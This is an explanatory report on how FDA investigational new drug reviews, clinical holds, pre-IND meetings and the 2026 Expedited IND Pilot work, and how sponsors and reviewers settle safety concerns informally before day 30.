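# Pre-IND meetings and informal FDA negotiation, and whether early AI testing could work the same way

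## What is an investigational new drug application, and what can the FDA do in thirty days?

In the United States, anyone who wants to test an unapproved drug on people must usually first file an investigational new drug application, or IND, with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA then has thirty days to object by ordering a clinical hold, which delays a proposed trial or suspends one already under way. Holds are uncommon. In *How do clinical holds impact drug development programs?*, the FDA counted 125 among the 1,410 initial INDs it received from October 2012 through September 2013. Yet many of the other trials start in a form that FDA staff asked for, because the developer changed its plan after reviewers raised a concern, without being ordered to.

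### What the sponsor files

Section 505 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act bans anyone from shipping a new drug across state lines without the FDA's approval, but the FDA will not approve a drug without evidence from trials in people. An investigational new drug application (IND) makes those trials possible. *SOPP 8201* (2026), an FDA staff procedure for clinical holds, describes it as a request for an exemption from the ban in order to run clinical studies. The detailed rules are in Part 312 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the government keeps up to date online in eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*. Part 312 still gives an older name for the IND, "Notice of Claimed Investigational Exemption for a New Drug", which describes the process fairly well, since the filer gives notice and claims an exemption. The exemption covers research only, so the filer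 may not sell the drug commercially or promote it as safe or effective.

The sponsor files the application. A sponsor is the person or organization that initiates a trial and takes responsibility for it, and can be a drug company, a university, a government agency or a single doctor. Most sponsors rely on investigators, typically doctors at hospitals and research sites, to give the drug to participants. Investigators follow a protocol, the written plan that specifies who can take part, what doses they get and for how long, and how staff will monitor them. An institutional review board, an ethics committee that protects participants, must also approve each trial.

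An IND has a fixed order of contents, but most of the argument between sponsors and reviewers is about three parts of it:

- **Animal and laboratory evidence.** The sponsor reports what the drug did in animals and in vitro, including its toxic effects after short and long exposure and, depending on the drug and the phase, its effects on reproduction and the developing fetus. For each toxicology study that mainly supports the safety of the trial, the sponsor must supply a full tabulation of the data, so that reviewers can work through it themselves. It must also identify the people who concluded from these results that the trial was reasonably safe to begin.
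- **Manufacturing.** The sponsor describes what is in the drug, who makes it and how, and the tests that establish its identity, strength, quality and purity. It also has to show that the drug stays stable for the planned length of the trial.
- **The trial plan.** This consists of a protocol for each planned study and an outline of the research for the coming year.

Sponsors usually add an investigator's brochure, which describes the drug's known effects and likely side effects for the doctors running the trial. They must also summarize any previous use of the drug in people, in any country. The amount of detail required depends on how new the drug is, its known or suspected risks, and the stage of research. A very short trial, for instance, needs only limited stability data.

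Human trials of a new drug are divided into phases. Phase 1 includes the first use of the drug in humans. Investigators closely monitor generally 20 to 80 patients or healthy volunteers to learn how the body handles the drug and what side effects appear as the dose increases. Phase 2 trials test whether the drug works against a particular disease, usually in no more than several hundred patients. Phase 3 trials enroll several hundred to several thousand people and gather the evidence on benefits and risks that the FDA needs to decide whether to approve the drug.

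In phase 1, FDA reviewers concentrate on the safety of the participants. From phase 2 on, they also judge whether the trial is scientifically sound enough to support a later decision on approval. A phase 1 protocol can therefore be fairly loose. It needs an estimate of the number of participants, the safety exclusions and a dosing plan, with full detail only on matters critical to safety, such as monitoring vital signs and blood chemistry.

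### The thirty-day default

Under section 312.40 of the regulations, an IND goes into effect thirty days after the FDA receives it, unless the FDA notifies the sponsor of a clinical hold. The FDA can also allow the trial to begin earlier by notifying the sponsor. The sponsor does not need an approval letter and can begin the trial after thirty days if the FDA has not responded.

Letting trials start when the FDA doesn't respond was a choice. The same regulations take the opposite approach to emergency research that enrolls patients without their informed consent under a special exception. The sponsor of such a trial needs the FDA's written authorization before starting it.

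Two FDA centers review INDs. The Center for Drug Evaluation and Research (CDER) handles mainly drugs, and the Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research (CBER) handles vaccines, blood products and cell and gene therapies. Both set staff deadlines around the default. Under CDER's manual, *IND Clinical Holds* (2018), reviewers who recommend a hold should file their review, or at least a memo describing the deficiencies, by day 30. Those who see no reason for a hold have until day 60, so they may finish their written review a month after the first volunteer could have taken the drug. At CBER, if day 30 falls on a weekend or a holiday, staff who want to impose a hold must contact the sponsor on the last working day before it.

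The thirty-day wait applies when the IND is new. Once the IND is in effect, a sponsor can add another trial as soon as it has sent the FDA the protocol and the institutional review board has approved it. The FDA can still order a hold at any time, but the trial may already have begun. When the FDA wrote these rules, one commenter proposed that holds take effect only after the sponsor had exhausted its appeals, except where participants' safety and rights were at stake. The FDA replied in *New Drug Antibiotic and Biologic Drug Product Regulations Part 3* that it had designed its hold procedures for a process that gives reviewers little time to decide.

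During the thirty days, reviewers can also ask questions, point out weaknesses and request more data. These communications are only advice unless they come with a hold order, so the sponsor does not have to change the trial or respond.

Some countries require less. Under Australia's Clinical Trial Notification scheme, the regulator does not review the study data before a trial starts, according to Mondaq's *The Race For Clinical Trials*. Members of Congress from both parties want the FDA to try something similar. The law firm Cooley surveyed their proposals in *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* in July 2026, when none was law. The FDA has meanwhile started its own Expedited IND Pilot and is taking applications until October 30 (FDA, 2026). Sponsors in the pilot will submit the parts of an IND as they finish them and get comments on each. Karim Mikhail, in *America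 Must Address Early Clinical Development*, written while he was acting director of CBER, explained that the thirty-day clock would start only when the last part arrived. The FDA can still order a hold, as National Law Review's *FDA Opens Applications for New Pilot to Shorten Drug Approval Times* points out, and the legal standards do not change. If the pilot works as planned, the main change will be that more discussion takes place before the clock starts.

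### Grounds for a hold

To order a hold, the FDA needs one of the grounds in section 312.42. For a phase 1 trial there are five:

1. **The trial would expose people to an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury.** Example: the drug could well cause a sudden, unpredictable reaction, and the protocol has every participant dosed at the same time.
2. **The investigators are not qualified to run it.** Example: the sponsor has put an eye surgeon with no training in oncology in charge of a trial of a toxic cancer drug.
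3. **The investigator's brochure is misleading, wrong or materially incomplete.** Example: the brochure leaves out seizures that the sponsor saw in dogs.
4. **The IND does not contain enough information to assess the risks.** Example: the animals received the drug for two weeks, and the protocol would give it to people for three months.
5. **The trial is for a life-threatening disease that affects both sexes, and it shuts out men or women who could have children because the drug might harm their fertility or their offspring.** Example: a leukemia trial admits no women under fifty for fear of birth defects. There are exceptions, for instance where a parallel study is open to the people excluded.

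The first example comes from the FDA's web page on holds, *IND Application Procedures*. The fourth is a concrete version of an example on that page, and the others are hypothetical.

In phases 2 and 3, the FDA can order a hold on any of the same five grounds, or because the plan is clearly deficient in design to meet its stated objectives. It could, for example, hold a trial that is supposed to show that a drug reduces deaths over five years but stops following its patients after six months. The regulations add grounds for special cases. For example, the FDA can stop a trial without proper controls if it is drawing patients away from a well-controlled one.

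The fourth ground offsets much of what the sponsor gains from the default. According to an archived CDER handbook, *Clinical Hold Decision*, the center uses a hold when it "does not believe, or cannot confirm" that a study avoids unreasonable risk. Reviewers can therefore impose a hold because information is missing, without proving danger, and the sponsor has to supply that information. Several of the FDA's published examples are of this kind, such as impurities that the sponsor has not characterized well enough for anyone to judge the hazard, or poor-quality animal studies with a warning sign that nobody has followed up.

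Under CDER's manual, reviewers should generally not raise at this stage the kind of deficiency that belongs to a marketing application.

### What a hold stops, and who can order one

If the trial has not started, no participant may receive the drug during a hold. If it is already running, investigators may not give the drug to anyone new, and they should take current participants off it unless the FDA specifically permits them to stay on it for their safety. A full hold covers every trial under the IND, while a partial hold covers only some of them or one part of a protocol. Unless patients face immediate and serious risk, the FDA must try to resolve the problem with the sponsor before ordering a hold. It can give the order by telephone, and it then has up to thirty days to send a written explanation.

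To get the hold lifted, the sponsor must send the FDA a "complete response" that addresses every deficiency in the hold letter. The FDA must answer in writing within thirty days. It can lift the hold, replace a full hold with a partial one, or keep the hold, which it may do because of new problems it finds in the response. If the response leaves something out, the thirty-day clock does not start.

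If the FDA misses its thirty-day deadline for answering a sponsor's complete response to a hold, the sponsor still may not proceed until the FDA notifies it that the hold is over. This differs from the initial IND filing, after which the sponsor may start by a known date unless the FDA acts. A sponsor under a hold can ask for reconsideration, but it must first take a scientific dispute to the officials who did the review. If every trial under an IND stays on hold for a year, the FDA may move the IND to inactive status, and it may terminate an IND that has been inactive for five years.

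Officials fairly low in the agency have the power to do all this. In CDER, the directors and acting directors of the review divisions hold it and may not delegate it further. A separate CDER manual made an exception for treatment INDs, which give seriously ill patients access to a drug outside an ordinary trial. Because these can expose thousands of patients to an unapproved drug, the FDA reserved holds on them for office directors, one level up. In CBER, the director of the division responsible for the clinical review makes the final decision. The review team must send that director its recommendation at least two business days before the deadline. Neither the head of the center nor the FDA commissioner has to sign an ordinary hold.

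A mid-level official can stop a trial with a phone call because the file does not contain enough information, and if that official does nothing, the trial goes ahead. Sponsors know this when a reviewer calls with a concern on day 20. The first question is how much sponsors and the FDA settle in such conversations, and in earlier ones, without any order. The second is whether early contact between AI developers and the government institutes that test their models before release could work the same way.

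## What happens at a pre-IND meeting, and does the advice bind anyone?

A sponsor can ask the FDA for advice before it files an IND, usually through a pre-IND meeting, in which FDA reviewers answer written questions about the planned application. The FDA can choose to answer in writing instead of meeting the sponsor. The sponsor does not have to follow the advice. The FDA tries to stick to it, but can change its mind once it has the full application.

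### From the request to the minutes

The FDA (2026) finalized its current guidance on formal meetings in August. The guidance sorts meetings into six types with different deadlines. Pre-IND meetings are Type B, as are the meetings that sponsors request before they apply to market a drug. The FDA negotiated the deadlines with the drug industry under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA). Companies pay fees that help fund drug reviews, and the FDA commits to performance goals in return.

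The sponsor begins with a written request. It has to explain the purpose of the meeting, summarize the relevant studies, propose an agenda, and list who will attend and which FDA experts the sponsor would like there. It should include the exact questions, grouped by discipline, so the FDA can tell whether it needs a toxicologist, a chemist or a physician to answer them. The FDA recommends no more than ten questions, counting subquestions.

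The FDA has 21 days to grant or deny the request. It can turn down a sponsor that asks too early or leaves out something essential. Timing matters because the FDA generally grants only one pre-IND meeting for each planned application. *Pre-IND Meetings*, a National Institutes of Health guide for drug developers, warns companies not to rush a request to appease their investors before they have the data to support their questions.

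When the FDA grants a meeting request, it also chooses the format, which can be in person, by video, by telephone, or a written response only. For most Type B meetings, it may substitute a written response only if the sponsor asked for one, but for pre-IND meetings it can do so whatever format the sponsor requested. A sponsor that thinks it needs a conversation can write back to explain why, and the FDA will reconsider.

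The sponsor then sends a briefing package summarizing the evidence at least 30 days before the meeting. At this stage, the FDA generally wants numerical results but not full protocols or study reports. It also asks sponsors to point out where their plan departs from published guidance or precedent. If the FDA agrees on day 21 to meet on day 60, the sponsor has only nine days to deliver the package. NIH therefore advises companies to have a nearly complete draft before they ask for the meeting.

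FDA reviewers discuss the package among themselves and send preliminary answers at least two days before the meeting. These often settle much of what the sponsor asked. The sponsor tells the FDA which questions it considers resolved and uses the meeting for the rest. If the answers satisfy it completely, it can ask to cancel the meeting, and if the FDA agrees, the preliminary answers become the official record. The FDA may refuse, because its reviewers can also use the meeting to raise things the sponsor did not ask about, such as a particular safety concern. The sponsor should not respond to an unwelcome answer with new data or a new plan, because reviewers may be unable to comment on it and the sponsor may have to request another meeting.

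An FDA staff member chairs the meeting, and FDA policy prohibits recording it. Sponsors usually don't need to present, because the reviewers have read the package. Someone, generally from the sponsor's side, sums up the agreements so that both sides can catch misunderstandings before the meeting ends.

The FDA writes the official minutes and sends them within 30 days of the meeting. They list agreements, disagreements, open issues and next steps. The FDA can add points that nobody raised at the meeting, but it has to mark them as additions. If the sponsor thinks the minutes are inaccurate, it can object. The FDA then either lets the minutes stand or issues an addendum, which also records any remaining objections. If the FDA responds in writing instead of holding a meeting, that response serves as the minutes.

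The sponsor has another 20 days to ask the FDA to clarify its advice, and the FDA has 20 days to reply. The sponsor can't use this step to introduce a new proposal. For a narrow new issue, such as the protocol for one animal study, it can request a Type D meeting, which the FDA schedules within 50 days.

If both sides take all the time they have, the process runs like this:

| Days after the FDA receives the request | Step |
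|---|---|
| 21 | The FDA grants or denies the request and sets the format |
| 30 | The sponsor's briefing package is due |
| 58 | The FDA sends preliminary answers |
| 60 | Meeting, or written response |
| 90 | The FDA sends the minutes |
| 110 | Last day for the sponsor to ask for clarification |
| 130 | The FDA replies |

With a written response there are no preliminary answers and no separate minutes, so the last two steps come 30 days earlier.

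The changes that the FDA listed in August include none of these pre-IND deadlines. According to FDA's *Formal Meetings Between the Food and Drug Administration and Sponsors or Applicants* (2026), the notice that accompanied the guidance, the FDA added examples of Type D meetings, clarified the rules for INTERACT meetings, which take place earlier in development, and explained which meeting formats it may grant. The guidance replaced a draft from September 2023 and is still based on the user-fee commitments for fiscal years 2023 through 2027. The FDA (2026) confirmed in the minutes of a May 20 public meeting that its negotiations with industry over the next set of commitments had ended, but Congress still has to renew the law.

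The deadlines are goals, and the guidance does not give a sponsor a legal right to a meeting by day 60.

### INTERACT meetings

Some sponsors need answers before they can design the studies that a pre-IND meeting would discuss. They can request an INTERACT meeting (Initial Targeted Engagement for Regulatory Advice on CDER and CBER ProducTs). These meetings are for novel products with a problem that could delay the first human trial and that the FDA's publications don't help solve.

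Suppose a company has a gene therapy that acts on a target found only in humans. Ordinary laboratory animals may not show its toxic effects, so the company does not know which study would convince the FDA that the therapy is safe enough to try. It could ask at an INTERACT meeting which animal model or non-animal test would be suitable. Other sponsors ask about complicated manufacturing processes or new drug-delivery devices.

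For an INTERACT meeting, the sponsor must already have chosen a specific product, or at least a strategy for deriving one. It can't request the meeting after it has had a pre-IND meeting or filed an IND. The schedule also differs from that of a pre-IND meeting. The sponsor sends its package with the request, the FDA again replies within 21 days, and the meeting takes place within 75 days. The sponsor receives preliminary answers at least five days before the meeting. If the discussion changes the advice, the FDA annotates those answers and sends them again within 30 days.

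### What sponsors ask, and how to ask it

Most of the discussion at a pre-IND meeting concerns the animal evidence, the manufacturing and the trial plan, the same three parts of the file that reviewers later examine during the thirty days. FDA's *Rare Diseases* (2018) lists topics in detail. It is a draft guidance that the agency considers applicable to common diseases as well.

Sponsors want to know whether they have tested the drug in the right species and whether their finished and planned animal studies are enough to justify a first dose in people. They can also ask which studies they may postpone. Research on cancer risk or on the developing fetus is slow and expensive, and the FDA may not need it before a short first trial. The FDA can be more flexible about animal data when the disease is life-threatening.

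The sponsor has to justify the dosing in the trial plan, including the range of doses, how many each participant gets, the interval between them, and the route, such as by mouth or injection. It should also explain how it will handle any toxic effects it saw in animals, for example by keeping exposure below a certain level, having investigators monitor the affected organ, or setting criteria for when they must stop dosing.

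One manufacturing question is whether people will get the same drug that the animals got. Companies often change how they make a drug as they prepare for human trials. If the trial batch contains an impurity that was not in the batch given to animals, the animal studies have not shown that the impurity is safe.

NIH advises sponsors to ask targeted questions, because they get more useful answers that way. A well-put question about animal studies might be: "Does the FDA agree that our 28-day toxicity studies in rats and dogs support 14 days of dosing in healthy volunteers?" The sponsor has made a proposal and supplied data, and reviewers can say yes, or say no and explain what is missing. A badly put version would be: "What toxicity studies do we need before our first trial?" Here the sponsor is asking the FDA to design the program for it. Reviewers would probably reply in general terms and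 refer it to guidance that it could have read beforehand. (Both questions are hypothetical.)

Even a good question may get a cautious answer. NIH tells companies to expect the FDA to answer some questions by saying that their plan "appears to be sufficient" but that it will make its final determination when it reviews the IND. This answer is still useful because it tells the sponsor that reviewers see no obvious problem in the summary, although they may still find one in the data.

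FDA's *Good Review Practice* (2013), a CDER staff manual, makes the center's reviewers responsible for pointing out serious problems with a drug's safety or effectiveness, whether or not the sponsor has asked about them. Reviewers have also seen confidential data on similar drugs from other companies. They may not reveal the data, but they can use what they have learned to recommend a better trial design or to tell a sponsor to look into a risk that may affect a whole class of drugs. A consultant who had seen only published studies could not give this advice.

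### "Not routine"

CDER's manual describes pre-IND meetings as "Not routine" and lists the situations in which to consider one:

- The drug is a new molecular entity, meaning roughly that its active ingredient has never been part of an approved drug.
- Public health depends on efficient development, as with treatments for the victims of a terrorist attack.
- The sponsor has already done much of the early development abroad, or it already has well-controlled trials to support a new use of a drug.
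- The sponsor plans to file what is known as a 505(b)(2) application, which relies partly on studies that others have done.

The first item already covers many drugs that are about to be tested in people for the first time. And under the August guidance, the FDA will honor requests for Type B meetings if the sponsor has reached the right stage of development. So "not routine" seems to mean that CDER does not expect a meeting before every IND, rather than that sponsors will have trouble getting one.

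A company that has run trials abroad for years may see no need for a pre-IND meeting when it brings a phase 3 trial to the United States. In its manual, CDER tells reviewers to recommend one anyway, so that both sides can agree on how much of the foreign data will count. If the company files without a meeting, reviewers still have to finish their safety review in thirty days, but they should warn the company that they will ordinarily need longer to judge whether the trial can support approval.

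The regulations mention pre-IND meetings in section 312.82, which deals with drugs for life-threatening and severely debilitating illnesses. The main purpose of these meetings is to agree on the design of the animal studies that must come before human testing. Section 312.47 covers later meetings, at the end of phase 2 and before a marketing application.

### Who has to follow the advice

The advice does not bind the sponsor. Section 312.41 allows the FDA to contact a sponsor about deficiencies at any time, orally or in writing, and to give advice on request. Under paragraph (c), reproduced in FindLaw's *Comment and advice on an IND*, these communications are "solely advisory" unless they contain a hold order, as are reviewers' comments during the thirty-day review. The wording is the same in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Comment and advice on an IND* (2011).

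A sponsor could therefore disregard all the advice from a pre-IND meeting and file its original plan. Ignoring advice is not itself grounds for a hold, but the problem the advice addressed may well be. If reviewers said that two weeks of animal data could not support three months of human dosing, and the sponsor files with only two weeks of data anyway, the FDA can order a hold for insufficient information. Under the manual, reviewers should separate critical points, such as potential hold issues, from comments that are only recommendations. A sponsor that receives comments sorted this way can tell which advice it can safely decline.

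Sponsors do make commitments at these meetings. The FDA records them in the minutes and, according to NIH, expects sponsors to keep them. NIH therefore recommends caution. A sponsor not ready to agree to a change can say that it will consider the advice. NIH also recommends that the IND list the sponsor's original questions, the FDA's answers and what the sponsor did about each. Reviewers can then see immediately where the sponsor did not follow the advice, so it needs a good reason for any departure.

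The FDA is not firmly bound either. In the manual, CDER says it will "strive to support" its critical recommendations unless a substantial scientific issue comes up. Any change in advice should be based on new scientific information or advances in medical practice, and reviewers should explain it to the sponsor in writing. A sponsor can cite this policy when a new reviewer contradicts an old one. But it is an aim in a staff manual, which CDER has said it will implement "as resources permit", and it covers critical recommendations, not every remark in the minutes.

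The FDA could not easily promise much more, because the reviewers at a pre-IND meeting have not seen the full data. For example, a company's briefing package might report no serious heart problems in dogs, and the reviewers might accept its proposed starting dose. The complete results in the IND might then show that several dogs developed an irregular heartbeat. If the earlier answer were binding, the FDA would have to let the trial start at that dose anyway.

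Circumstances can also change between the meeting and the filing. The average gap is more than a year, according to Nguyen in *An Express Lane To Clinical Testing?*. In that time, the sponsor may change its manufacturing process, or another company's drug of the same type may injure someone. CDER tries to keep the same review team from the pre-IND stage onward, which should at least reduce reversals caused by staff changes.

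### The Expedited IND Pilot

A sponsor usually gets one formal chance to hear from all the FDA disciplines together before it files, as FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into Focus* points out. It may then work alone for a year before learning whether the reviewers are satisfied. The FDA's Expedited IND Pilot would replace that single consultation with a series.

The pilot is part of Operation TrialBlazer, a plan to keep early clinical research in the United States, motivated largely by competition from China and Australia, where first trials start faster. The Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the FDA, launched the plan on June 22, 2026 (Laurent 2026, *FDA Operation TrialBlazer*). Two days later, the FDA published its proposal for the pilot and asked for comments (Mondaq, *FDA Explores Expediting Clinical Trials*). It announced the final design on September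 15.

Each sponsor in the pilot works with a "qualified research institution", which can be an academic medical center, a hospital network, a contract research company or a regulatory consultancy. The institution gives expert recommendations on the animal studies, the manufacturing and the clinical plan, but the sponsor still owns the IND. The FDA comments on each part of the IND before the formal filing, so the sponsor can fix problems early. For example, if the reviewers find that an animal study is too short, they can tell the sponsor while it is still working on manufacturing, and it can run a longer study in the meantime. Under the ordinary process, the sponsor might not find out until it had filed the whole IND and the thirty-day review had begun.

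The FDA hopes that finding problems earlier will reduce the risk of a hold during the thirty-day review. It also wants to learn whether sponsors can do other work at the same time, such as obtaining ethics approval and preparing hospitals for the trial. If the model works, the FDA may later formally accredit research institutions.

Under Operation TrialBlazer, the FDA has also opened a more informal channel, the Phase 1 Contact Center, where specialists answer questions by telephone and email and can put a sponsor in touch with experts inside the agency. The FDA has also clarified how much manufacturing information it needs for a first trial, because some companies were sending more than necessary. It projects that these companies could save six to twelve months by preparing only what this phase requires.

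Many of the comments on the June proposal were about the research institutions. The trade group PhRMA asked the FDA for a transparent way to select, certify and oversee them, according to RAPS's *Pharmaceutical groups raise questions about FDA’s expedited IND pilot*. BIO, which represents biotechnology companies, asked who at the FDA would decide which institutions qualify, and suggested that they might have to complete a mock review first. The MRCT Center (2026), an academic clinical trials group, supported the goal of faster first trials but warned that the pilot could add complexity, cost and conflicts of interest unless the FDA clearly defined the institutions' role. *Expedited Investigational New Drug (IND) Pilot Program* (2026), by the nonprofit National Center for Health Research, opposed the pilot as proposed but agreed that outside experts could improve applications. The final program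 has conflict-of-interest requirements.

The FDA has not yet announced any participants. It plans to choose eight to ten pairs of sponsors and institutions by December 18, but Mondaq's *FDA Launches Expedited IND Pilot Program, Begins Accepting Applications* notes that the dates may change depending on the number of applications.

A group of this size can't show whether the pilot prevents holds. In the FDA's count from 2012 and 2013, about 9 percent of initial INDs ended up on hold. At that rate, ten sponsors would have roughly a 40 percent chance of avoiding holds entirely even if the pilot made no difference. The participants may also be better prepared than most, because the FDA will judge the applications against one another and give priority to sponsors that already have enough preliminary data for it to evaluate their timelines, as National Law Review explains. The FDA could learn more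 by counting the problems that its reviewers still find during the thirty days, including those that sponsors fix in time to avoid a hold.

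## How are safety concerns settled during the thirty-day review?

The FDA and the sponsor settle safety concerns mostly by telephone and email, often in the last ten days of the review. FDA staff call a problem that could justify a clinical hold a "potential hold issue". When reviewers find one, they normally have to raise it with the sponsor before they can stop the trial. If the sponsor answers their questions or changes its plan in time, the FDA issues no hold order and the trial can start on schedule.

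### The duty to talk first

Under section 312.42(c) of the regulations (eCFR), the FDA must "attempt to discuss and satisfactorily resolve the matter with the sponsor" unless patients face immediate and serious risk.

The exception mainly matters for trials that are already running. During the review of a first trial, nobody has taken the drug yet, so reviewers can rarely argue that a patient is in immediate danger. CBER also skips the discussion when a sponsor has stopped its own trial for safety reasons and is still investigating the cause, because there is nothing to negotiate until the sponsor knows what happened.

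The FDA only has to attempt to discuss its concerns with the sponsor before imposing a hold. When it wrote the rule in 1987, one commenter complained that this could mean anything from a casual phone call to a formal meeting. The commenter wanted 48 hours' notice of a hold for safety reasons, longer notice of any other hold, and a right to meet or telephone the responsible official before the hold took effect. The agency refused all three requests in its *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*. It promised a good faith attempt, but said the form of contact would depend on how imminent the danger was, who was available on each side, and other circumstances. A sponsor therefore has no guaranteed time to respond.

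In January 2026, CBER added a policy for sponsors that its staff can't reach. If staff have tried, for example by phone or email, and nobody answers, they may impose the hold without discussing the problem with the sponsor. A small company whose only regulatory contact is on a plane on day 29 could lose its chance to fix the trial before the hold.

FDA reported in *Submitting and Reviewing Complete Responses to Clinical Holds* (2000) that, in its experience, these discussions can resolve most potential holds, particularly those over inadequate monitoring of patients. It gave no figures, and the statement is 26 years old and describes the agency's own conduct. Still, it is a fairly direct acknowledgment that formal holds involve only the problems left after most have been resolved.

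### From receipt to day 30

FDA staff manuals describe how each center fits the discussion into the thirty days.

At CBER, a reviewer who finds a potential hold issue tells the regulatory project manager, who runs the review and is the sponsor's main contact. The project manager then arranges a meeting, which can be an email exchange, between the reviewers with concerns and their branch chiefs. Each branch chief supervises reviewers in one discipline, such as toxicology or manufacturing, and must agree that the concern is a potential hold issue before anyone discusses it with the sponsor. This should make it harder for a single reviewer to use the threat of a hold to get a change that the rest of the agency considers optional.

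Under SOPP 8201, the FDA procedure for CBER staff, the center aims to request any missing information by day 21 and gives the sponsor a deadline to respond. The sponsor should say how long it expects to need. Reviewers then assess the response and decide what to recommend. The project manager sends their recommendation and reasons to the director of the clinical division, who usually replies by email.

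CDER suggests a somewhat later schedule. FDA's *Good Review Management Principles and Practices for Effective IND Development and Review* (2013) recommends that each CDER review division hold an internal safety meeting by day 25. Reviewers from all disciplines attend with their managers and compare findings, including problems they have seen with similar drugs. The meeting should leave the sponsor enough time to respond to requests for "relatively easy fixes", such as minor protocol changes that add safety monitoring. Without a discussion, even a problem this small might lead to a hold.

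CDER's discussion with the sponsor must include a manager at the level of team leader or higher, and staff must document it, under the FDA manual on holds, MAPP 6030.1. If the division wants advice from the office director, one level up, it should get that before contacting the sponsor. A team leader who disagrees with their own reviewer files a separate review, and the project manager makes sure that the division director sees both recommendations.

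| | CBER | CDER |
|---|---|---|
| Internal meeting | When reviewers find a potential hold issue | By day 25 |
| Request to the sponsor | By day 21, if resources allow | Before day 30 |
| Manager's role | Branch chief agrees to the concern beforehand | Team leader or higher joins the discussion |
| Recommendation to the director | At least two business days before the deadline | No set day |
| Final decision | Director of the clinical division | Director of the review division |

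This leaves very little time for the sponsor to answer and for reviewers to consider the answer. If the FDA receives an IND on a Monday, day 21 is a Monday and day 30 is a Wednesday. A CBER team that sends its questions on day 21 must make its recommendation by the following Monday, day 28. The sponsor must reply by Thursday to give reviewers one full working day to read the answer. A CDER team that first meets on day 25, a Friday, has three working days left for the sponsor's answer and its own decision.

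The dates are also only targets. CBER adopted its day-21 goal in December 2023 and qualified it with "as resources allow". CDER's 2013 manual also describes its dates as goals, not actual timelines. Staffing has become a bigger concern since then. Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Enhancing Early-Stage Drug Development in the United States* (2026) reports on a March 2026 roundtable where participants from industry, universities, patient groups and regulatory agencies discussed how to speed up early trials. It cites worries about a reduction of about 20 percent in the FDA's workforce. The foundation is a nonprofit that Congress created to support the FDA, and the biotechnology trade group BIO paid for the meeting. Participants suggested a lighter review for drugs with well-understood mechanisms, so that reviewers could spend more time with sponsors of unfamiliar ones. If an overloaded team doesn't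 reach the toxicology data until day 27, it can still find a problem, but the sponsor will have much less time to fix it.

In January, CBER also removed the word "resolvable" throughout its procedures, which suggests that staff should now raise potential hold issues with sponsors even when they don't expect to resolve them. The same revision dropped the step of notifying senior leadership about holds.

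### When the problem is in someone else's file

Some sponsors can't answer the FDA's questions because they have never seen the relevant data. A gene therapy company, for instance, might buy an ingredient from a supplier that keeps its manufacturing method secret. The supplier can give the details directly to the FDA in a master file, and the company's IND can refer to that file.

If the master file has a deficiency that could lead to a hold, CBER tells the sponsor that the file does not adequately support its IND. CBER may name the general subject of the deficiency, but it gives the details only to the supplier. It can't discuss the IND with the supplier, because the IND is also confidential, so it asks the two companies to talk to each other. The supplier must correct its file and give the sponsor a signed letter confirming the correction, and the sponsor then adds the letter to its IND.

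All of this has to happen within the same thirty days. A question that a sponsor could have answered in an afternoon now involves two companies and two sets of FDA correspondence, and the sponsor can't judge for itself whether the answer is adequate.

### Which problems sponsors can fix in days

NIH's *Responding to a Clinical Hold* (2024) attributes clinical holds to unresolved questions about the trial's design, its safety, the animal data or the product's quality. Whether a sponsor can resolve such a question before day 30 depends mainly on whether it must produce new evidence.

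Changes to the protocol are the easiest, because the sponsor only has to rewrite a document. It can:

- **Add monitoring.** If the drug raised liver enzymes in dogs, investigators can test volunteers' blood every two days instead of once a week.
- **Lower the dose** or increase it in smaller steps.
- **Dose people one at a time**, with a waiting period after the first.
- **Change who can take part.** A drug that slows the heart may be acceptable in a trial that excludes people with a slow pulse.
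- **Add a stopping rule**, such as ending the dosing if two volunteers have the same serious reaction.

Sponsors can also quickly supply information they already have. If reviewers can't tell whether the drug caused a lesion in the rats, the sponsor may have microscope slides and data from untreated rats that settle the question. If the investigator's brochure leaves out a side effect, the sponsor can correct it in a day.

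A company that has dosed animals for two weeks but needs a three-month toxicology study cannot finish that study during the review. Even if it started on the day the FDA called, the animals would still be taking the drug two months after the deadline, and pathologists would then have to examine their tissues. An impure product can take just as long to fix, because the company may need to identify the contaminant, test whether it is toxic, or make a new batch without it. The list of grounds for a hold does not mention manufacturing faults separately, but the FDA explained in 1987 that it would order a hold if a fault posed an unreasonable and significant risk to participants.

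Sometimes the sponsor can change the trial instead of producing more evidence. The company with only two weeks of animal data could cut its trial from three months to two weeks and run the longer animal study in the meantime. A company with an impure batch might be able to switch to an older, cleaner one, perhaps the batch it gave the animals. Both companies would have to drop or postpone part of the trial they wanted, but they could start on time. This only works if the smaller trial is still worth running. If the drug needs two months to have any effect, two weeks of dosing may still show how the body handles it but won't show whether it works.

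Reviewers focus on safety in phase 1, so they seldom raise purely scientific weaknesses as potential reasons to hold a first trial. The FDA accepted in 1987 that a few poorly designed studies would go ahead as a result. For later phases, it decided that a trial's design had to be "clearly deficient" to justify a hold, partly to guarantee that it would not stop trials over trivial or easily correctable flaws.

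### How the review can end

An IND can leave the thirty-day review in five ways.

**The trial proceeds as filed.** Reviewers find no potential hold issue, or the sponsor persuades them there isn't one by explaining data they already have. The sponsor may hear nothing, or the FDA may confirm that the trial can start. For example, the office that handles INDs for studies of generic drugs emails sponsors that it has identified no hold deficiencies "at this time" and that the study may proceed.

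**The trial proceeds after a negotiated change.** The sponsor amends its protocol or another part of the IND, and the change satisfies reviewers before day 30. Either side can propose it. Under FDA's *Review of Investigational New Drug Applications (Bio-INDs)* (2022), the director responsible for safety in the generic drugs office meets with the sponsor and FDA experts and can suggest changes that would resolve the concern. Reviewers there may also write to the sponsor about "easily addressed" hold issues, but only if they have time.

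**The trial proceeds with non-hold comments.** Reviewers recommend something that the sponsor doesn't have to do before starting the trial, such as taking an extra blood sample to measure how fast the drug leaves the body. In its 2000 guidance, the FDA explained that a request for more data is not a hold if the sponsor can begin without waiting for the agency to review the data and give permission. These comments can arrive after the trial has begun. Reviewers in the generic drugs office decide whether and when to look at a sponsor's response.

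Some sponsors seem to treat optional requests as mandatory. Participants at the March roundtable complained about a "drift" in which optional items had become requirements in practice. They recommended that the FDA clarify which data it requires and improve its hold letters and "safe to proceed" messages. The Reagan-Udall Foundation did not measure how common this is, and companies that pay for extra studies have a reason to complain about them. Still, a sponsor that gets a list of requests on day 22 may comply with all of them rather than risk refusing one that turns out to be mandatory.

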